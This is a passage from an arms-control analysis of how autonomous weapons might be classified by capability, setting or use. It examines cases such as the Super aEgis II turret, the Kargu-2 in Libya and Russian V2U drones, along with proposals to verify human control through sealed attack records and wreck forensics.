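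Defenders also point to decades of use with few known accidents, which is a reasonable argument for keeping automatic defences. Hawley accepts that large missile attacks require a high level of automation, and that crews who trust the machine too little can be as dangerous as those who trust it too much. But the long record is weak evidence that vetoes work, because a ship may carry an automatic mode for thirty years and hardly ever switch it on near civilian aircraft. Judging the mode's safety requires knowing how many hours it was active and how many friendly aircraft were within range, as well as the number of accidents.

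Better training is the more promising part of their case. Hawley cites nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks as organisations that do dangerous, unpredictable work with few failures because their people stay wary and look for small errors. He says Patriot units never reached that standard. If they could, supervision might become much more than nominal, but this would require longer training and keeping soldiers in the same job for years.

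### The vetoes nobody counts

Accident records omit most of the cases in which an operator stopped a wrong shot, because these usually leave no public trace, while wrongly letting a missile go may lead to an inquiry. Suppose one crew faces 100 false alarms and stops 98 of the shots, while another faces two and stops neither. Each crew shoots down two friendly aircraft, so their accident reports would look alike even though the first crew caught nearly all of the machine's errors.

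Even the detailed reports on Gettysburg do not establish whether an operator intervened to stop an attack. The ship targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, perhaps because somebody noticed the mistake, or perhaps only because the engagement had not got that far. The missile aimed at the second jet passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", but not whether a sailor commanded this. If one did, it would be a rare public example of an operator aborting a wrongful attack after launch.

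Armies could get better figures from exercises that show crews a known number of false tracks among real ones, in both firing modes. They could record how many wrong shots the crews stopped, how long the crews took, and how many shots at real missiles they stopped by mistake. The last figure is necessary because a crew that vetoed every shot would stop all the wrong ones but leave its own side undefended against missiles.

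## Does the class follow what a weapon can do, how it is set or how it is used?

An army can own a weapon with an autonomous mode and never switch it on, so the weapon's class may depend on whether a definition goes by capability, setting or use. The 2026 Geneva text goes mainly by capability. Britain disliked the definitions proposed by a House of Lords committee because they did the same. Treaty drafters also have to consider which of these facts anyone outside the army could check.

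### Four ways to limit a weapon

Suppose the owner of the roadside munition announces that it fires only with an operator's approval. That claim could be based on any of four limits.

| Limit | Example | What it takes to reverse | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers never built the function | A munition with no target sensor | New hardware, or only new software if the sensors and computer are already there | Missing hardware |
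| Someone removed the function | Spider's battlefield override | Putting back a function that engineers have already designed | Little, if the function was software and the owner kept a copy |
| A software lock blocks the function | A gun that needs a password before it can fire | The key, a new setting or a modified program | The lock, if the owner shows the code, but not who has the key |
| Orders forbid the function | A rule to keep the switch on approval | Another order | Nothing on the weapon, only documents and training |

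Missing hardware is the most reliable limit, because someone has to design, fit and test the new part, though a distant sensor can replace one that the munition lacks. When a weapon already carries good sensors and a computer, adding autonomous attack may only require new software, as Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other academics who want a ban. If a weapon can already find, track and rank targets and then waits for a "go" signal, they think converting it could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

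Bullfrog, an anti-drone gun turret from the American company Allen Control Systems, seems to be such a weapon. According to TechSpot, it detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator for approval to fire. The company says "robust software protections" prevent it from attacking people or other targets on its own. If so, this software lock is the main thing separating Bullfrog from an autonomous weapon. The lock's strength depends on whether the buyer can unlock it or has to ask the company.

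An order is easier to reverse than a lock, but it can still be effective. A disciplined army may obey an order for decades, and a lock may fail if soldiers don't keep its password secret.

Gubrud and Altmann point to one obstacle that applies to all four limits. A powerful autonomous weapon would probably need extensive testing in its autonomous mode, and a large testing programme is hard to hide. This is plausible for a fleet of robotic aircraft in peacetime, but much less so for cheap drones in a war, where an army can try out new software in combat and lose dozens of drones without anyone noticing a test.

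### Gun turrets on the Korean model

DODAAM, a South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to carry out a whole engagement alone, including questioning and warning an intruder through a loudspeaker. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), prospective buyers worried that the turret would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then gave it three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it by hand. In the second, the turret acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time.

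DODAAM told researchers that every user had chosen the first of these settings, but the company has an interest in reassuring people, and it is unclear how it would know if a customer later changed the setting. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the turret to protect air bases and other important sites. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, a catalogue entry, lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the turret's features. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site that gives few sources, says that DODAAM can modify most of the safety features if a customer wants automatic fire, and that it is unclear whether the turret has ever fired at people in that mode.

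The turret is therefore autonomous if it is classified by what it can do, but apparently not if it is classified by how it is set. The difference is important because the turret is meant for use against people. It can detect a person up to 3 km away in daylight, but it recognises targets mainly by heat and movement, which do not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. If its owners switched on the unsupervised mode, it would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people.

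There is less agreement about Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1, an older South Korean turret. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) cites news reports, a roboticist and a university study for the US Navy's research office as evidence that it could select and attack intruders while an operator supervised. One of his sources, the leader of the team that built the turret, said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot could make that decision. The quotation is weak evidence for this, because "should" could equally describe how the team had designed the turret.

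Samsung Techwin denied that the turret had an autonomous mode. In 2007 it said that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green argues that neither the company nor South Korea could have admitted to an autonomous mode, because both had already received bad press over "killer robots" on the border. If he is right, Samsung would have denied the mode whether or not it existed, so the denial is poor evidence that it didn't.

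SIPRI's later account supports the company. It says that the SGR-A1 could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took over, and that South Korea had retired it by 2017. The two accounts also disagree about its location. Velez-Green places it in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, while SIPRI says that the armistice forbids such weapons there and that it was never fielded in the zone. This disagreement over the location of a stationary gun suggests that researchers were unlikely to establish what its software allowed.

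### A drone that waits for consent

Anduril's Altius drones are marketed with an operator on the loop but reportedly run with one in the loop. The company's Lattice software lets them recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack as a group under one operator.

It is not clear which of the four limits applies to the Altius. Just Security attributes its restriction to "system design and standard operating procedure", which suggests both a lock and an order. The same article says more generally that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", which would mean an order without a lock. If only procedure requires consent, an operator who skips a step may allow an attack without it.

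The chief executive said in 2023 that the operator decides on each attack. This is fairly good evidence of how the company then expected customers to use the Altius, but he may have been describing one customer's rules, and his statement does not bind an army that buys the drone today.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 case raises the opposite suspicion, that users went beyond what the maker says the weapon does. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on an ICRC website, reproduces a March 2021 account by the UN's panel of experts. It covers fighting in Libya in 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters.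 It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

These sentences establish less than the headlines about them suggested. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. "Programmed to attack" without a data link describes a capability, and a link may have been working at the time. The panel reported significant casualties among Haftar's units, but artillery and other aircraft were attacking them too. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that a drone acting autonomously had killed anyone.

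The panel may even have been describing what the Kargu-2 can do rather than how it was used in the attack. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) uses almost the same words as the panel to describe an autonomous mode in which users can program the drone to attack without a data connection. Al-Monitor could have taken the wording from the panel's report, but similar phrases also appear in sales material. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone*, a product description from November 2020, already mentioned "both autonomous and manual modes".

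Turkish officials and the manufacturer deny that the drone chose its targets:

- Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that forces had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times. They said that it flew to the target area autonomously and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.
- The head of STM, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to The EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia.
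- İsmail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied that the drone attacked autonomously, but added: "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field" (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*).

Demir's remark is the most useful of the three because it went against the impression he was trying to give. It suggests that engineers could provide an autonomous mode, but leaves open whether anyone used it. Apart from that remark, the denials are about as weak as the brochures. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, a contractor's claims of artificial intelligence are often no more credible than a user's claim that a human was in the loop.

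A government that relied on STM's descriptions of its Kargu drone could classify it differently depending on which document it used. In a 2025 press release, STM called a Kargu with a seeker for radio signals "fully autonomous". STM's brochure for the same combination, *KARGU*, says that the drone detects targets that emit radio signals autonomously but attacks them with a man in the loop. The press release may refer only to navigation and detection.

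UNIDIR points out that if the drone's software only locked on to a target and tracked it, the drone would resemble a heat-seeking missile. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer quoted in Rešlová's teaching case, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was".

### Russian drones and the strike of July 2026

The evidence about Russia's V2U is better because Ukraine has recovered some of the drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone has a camera, stored images and a processor that can run AI software.

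Much of this equipment is also useful for navigation. When jamming blocks satellite signals, the drone can find its way by comparing what its camera sees with the stored images. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that the drone's ability to find targets depends on how well its models were trained. The hardware shows that target selection was possible. Only the software or a record of attacks could show whether it worked and how often it picked the right target.

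The drone may also have had a link to an operator. Investigators found a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. An operator might have watched through the mobile network, or the drone might have used the network only to report its position. If the drone selects its own targets, a link that let an operator stop it would take it out of China's class, but not out of the Pentagon's or the ICRC's.

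On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found unencrypted, still readable object-recognition software in the wreckage, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Ukrainian military examined the remains of drones from several attacks and believes it can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

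Readable code is much stronger evidence than a sales brochure or a list of parts because it can show what the drone was looking for. But it is still mainly evidence of capability, and the investigators belong to one side in the war. To establish what happened on 6 July, they would also need to show that no person had picked the target. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article (Dubow, 2026), states that the drone had no connection to its "original operator" and determined targets on its own. The phrase "original operator" implies that someone controlled the drone earlier in its flight, so it matters what that person had set it to attack.

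Accounts of the deaths differ too. Dubow writes that the drone delivered a lethal payload. Tu.no reports that it was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall, and that the wreckage killed the three civilians. On Tu.no's account, the software did not select the people who died, though it may have selected the petrol station.

### "No one has fielded" and "already fielding"

Bondar and Mande write in their 2026 paper for CSIS that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself. This seems to contradict their statement that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". They also describe the V2U as "fully autonomous" in the sentence right after the first statement.

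The statements are compatible if they use different standards. The paper earlier describes genuine autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it work out the rest, including its route, how to navigate without GPS, what to attack and how to strike. A drone that searches a set area for vehicles and picks one would not meet that standard if people had planned its route and method of attack, but it would still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

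Alternatively, "fielding" may refer to trials with small numbers of drones, while "fielded" means general use. The second statement may also be too strong. It comes in a passage urging the United States to begin experimenting before Russia gets further ahead, and the paper offers no evidence there beyond its earlier mention of the V2U. The first statement seems the safer description of the drones in general use, but it should not reassure anyone who thinks selecting a target is enough to make a weapon autonomous.

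Other assessments also distinguish between finishing an attack and choosing a target. The Institute for the Study of War's earlier *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed operators for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with them. In November 2026 *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute, stated as fact that Russian drones and missiles can lock on to targets automatically and continue after losing contact. It attributed the more serious claim, that some now search for and choose their own targets, to Ukrainian intelligence.

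### Ukrainian drones that finish alone

Ukraine has a strong reason to automate the last part of an attack because a drone may lose its radio link as it approaches a jammer or drops behind a hill. An operator marks a target on the video, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the rest of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists this kind of navigation and tracking among the specific functions that AI improves and describes the use of AI as partial.

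Like the earlier Switchblade 600, such a drone is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. An observer near the target might see it dive on a truck with no radio signal, just as it would if it had found the truck by itself. Ukrainian labels don't help much either, since Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomous weapons and its military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", according to the same CSIS study.

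Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields, is a harder case because the drones could identify and rank targets themselves after losing the signal. They might count as autonomous if classified by capability alone, but they were semi-autonomous in use if they attacked only within the groups of targets that operators had picked. It would help to know how many drones lost contact and whether any of them then hit something outside its group.

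| Weapon | Stated mode | Reported use | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II | Three modes, from manual fire to no supervision | All users chose manual fire | SIPRI, citing DODAAM | Good on capability; weak on use, which rests on the maker's word |
| SGR-A1 | An operator must fire | Possible supervised automatic mode | Velez-Green; SIPRI | Weak on both sides |
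| Altius | Operator on the loop | Operator decides on each attack | Just Security, citing Anduril | Moderate, but only for 2023 |
| Kargu-2, Libya | An operator presses a button and can cancel | Programmed to attack without a data link | UN panel, in Rešlová; denials in Al-Monitor | Good that forces used it; weak that it chose targets |
| V2U | Unknown | Searches for and selects targets | Ukrainian intelligence, in Long War Journal | Moderate on capability; weak on particular attacks |
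| Russian drone, 6 July 2026 | Unknown | AI chose the final target | Katola; Tu.no | Fairly good on capability; moderate on use |
| Spiderweb drones | Operators select, software can finish | The same, as far as anyone has reported | Just Security | Moderate |

Evidence of what a weapon could do is usually better than evidence of what it did, because parts and code can survive an attack, but the operator's decision leaves no trace on the wreckage.

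### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

Arms inspectors have usually looked for physical differences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside but carried different warheads. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. No comparable instrument can measure whether a drone needs permission to attack. The paper adds that methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

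A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous attack alone, because inspectors could look for guns and bomb racks on vehicles with no room for a crew. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks it is too late for the broader ban, since around 40 countries already own armed drones. Under the narrower ban, permitted and prohibited drones could be physically identical. Armies would hardly let foreign inspectors read their control software, and even if they did, someone could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Altmann therefore considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously.

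Some bans work without inspection. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and they argue that nothing slows the collapse of these agreements when trust declines. Both views could be right, because a ban is easier to keep when the weapon offers little advantage. A drone that can still find targets under jamming offers a large advantage, so a ban on it would probably need oversight.

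### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to check attacks afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to choose the target and order each attack, with narrow exceptions for supervised defences against incoming projectiles. States would prove that they had complied as follows:

1. The control station records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
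2. Software computes a "hash" of this record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single bit.
3. A "glass box", a monitoring device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. A second one on the weapon logs when it fired and receives the station's code over their link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes from time to time. The state keeps the recordings.
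5. Months later, the organisation can ask for the recording of an attack, compute its hash and compare it with the stored code.

A match shows that nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The command's timestamp must be earlier than the shot's, and the station's code on the weapon shows that the weapon and station were in contact. The codes contain no information about tactics, so anyone who stole the whole database would learn very little.

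The organisation could check a random sample of attacks instead of examining every one. Suppose a state has recorded 10,000 attacks, of which 100 were autonomous, and an investigator can recognise the autonomous ones from the recordings. If the organisation requests 200 recordings at random, it has about an 87% chance of finding at least one autonomous attack. If only 10 of the 10,000 were autonomous, the chance falls to about 18%. Random checks would therefore be likely to detect a regular practice but would probably miss a rare one.

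The organisation could also request recordings of suspicious attacks. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. The second sign is not always reliable. STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits* describes a live-fire test in which a group of Kargu drones divided itself among three targets and attacked them all on a single operator's command. If the operator had chosen the three targets, the attack was semi-autonomous, however many drones took part.

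A hash also cannot show that a recording was genuine when the state sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. A state could film a soldier at a console while software sent the commands, or keep unregistered weapons without glass boxes.

Drones that explode on their targets are a more serious difficulty because there are so many of them. Altmann proposes that these weapons send their data to the control station just before the attack, so that the station can compute both codes. That requires a working link at the point when many drones in Ukraine lose theirs. If the link failed, the record would still show an operator marking a truck, but it would not prove that the drone hit that truck. An investigator could not tell a lawful attack from one in which the drone lost contact and attacked something else. Altmann's list of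 remaining work includes rules for such weapons and a systematic study of cheating.

Where the scheme did work, it could establish who fired, and the recording would show what was on the screen and how many seconds passed before the operator approved the attack. One would need that evidence to tell a real decision from a nominal one.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remotely controlled attacks, and regards political will as the main problem. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more pessimistic and called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann agrees with the commission about inspection in advance, but his view about records will remain uncertain until someone builds the glass boxes and tries to cheat them.

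### Clues in the wreckage

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a drone operated autonomously without needing its owner's consent. Armies lose drones in huge numbers, and investigators can collect the wrecks and examine their parts, flight logs and software, as Ukraine did after the July strike. The paper suggests two physical tests. A drone that cannot receive remote commands probably operated autonomously, and one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have done so. Finding such a chip is only weak evidence of autonomy, because the drone may use it to follow a target that a person chose.

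Both tests need qualifying. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no receiver, although a person selected its target before launch. The lack of an AI chip suggests that a drone does not recognise vehicles in video, but the early Harpy hunted radars without such a chip, and a pressure mine needs no chip of any kind. Kallenborn's second test therefore fits a definition based on AI much better than it fits the Pentagon's or the ICRC's.

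He acknowledges that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The readable code from Zaporizhzhia may have been a lucky find, and an army that knows investigators are reading its software has good reason to start encrypting it. Investigators can also use intercepted orders, training manuals and official policy alongside evidence from the wreck, though a state breaking a ban is unlikely to publish any of these.

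### What each basis would miss

Capability is the easiest basis for outsiders to check, though they can confirm that a weapon has a capability more easily than they can rule it out. Examining a captured drone can reveal that it was able to select targets, but a drone without that software could have it installed later. A class based on capability would include the Super aEgis II even if every owner always fired it by hand. Such a class could miss a munition that has no sensor and takes its orders from targeting software elsewhere, unless inspectors examined the whole network.

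Classifying a weapon by its current setting would be almost useless to outsiders, because soldiers could leave it in approval mode during an inspection and switch it to automatic that night. The setting is still useful to commanders, who can check their own weapons every hour and punish anyone who changes the mode without permission.

How a weapon is used comes closest to showing whether a person chose the target, which is what most people want to know. Outsiders can check this only after an attack, and usually only if the owner has kept sealed records or a wreck contains a good log. A class based on use would miss a warehouse full of drones that are ready to search for targets but have not yet flown, as well as attacks in places that no investigator can reach.

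Negotiators could base some rules on a weapon's capability and others on its use. Any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself would have to carry recording equipment, but a state would break the rules only if it used the weapon in a forbidden way. The owners of a Super aEgis II could then keep it if they recorded every shot. This would answer much of Britain's complaint about banning weapons for their potential. It would do little about a government that refused to install the recording equipment, and investigators would then still depend on what they could find in the wreckage.
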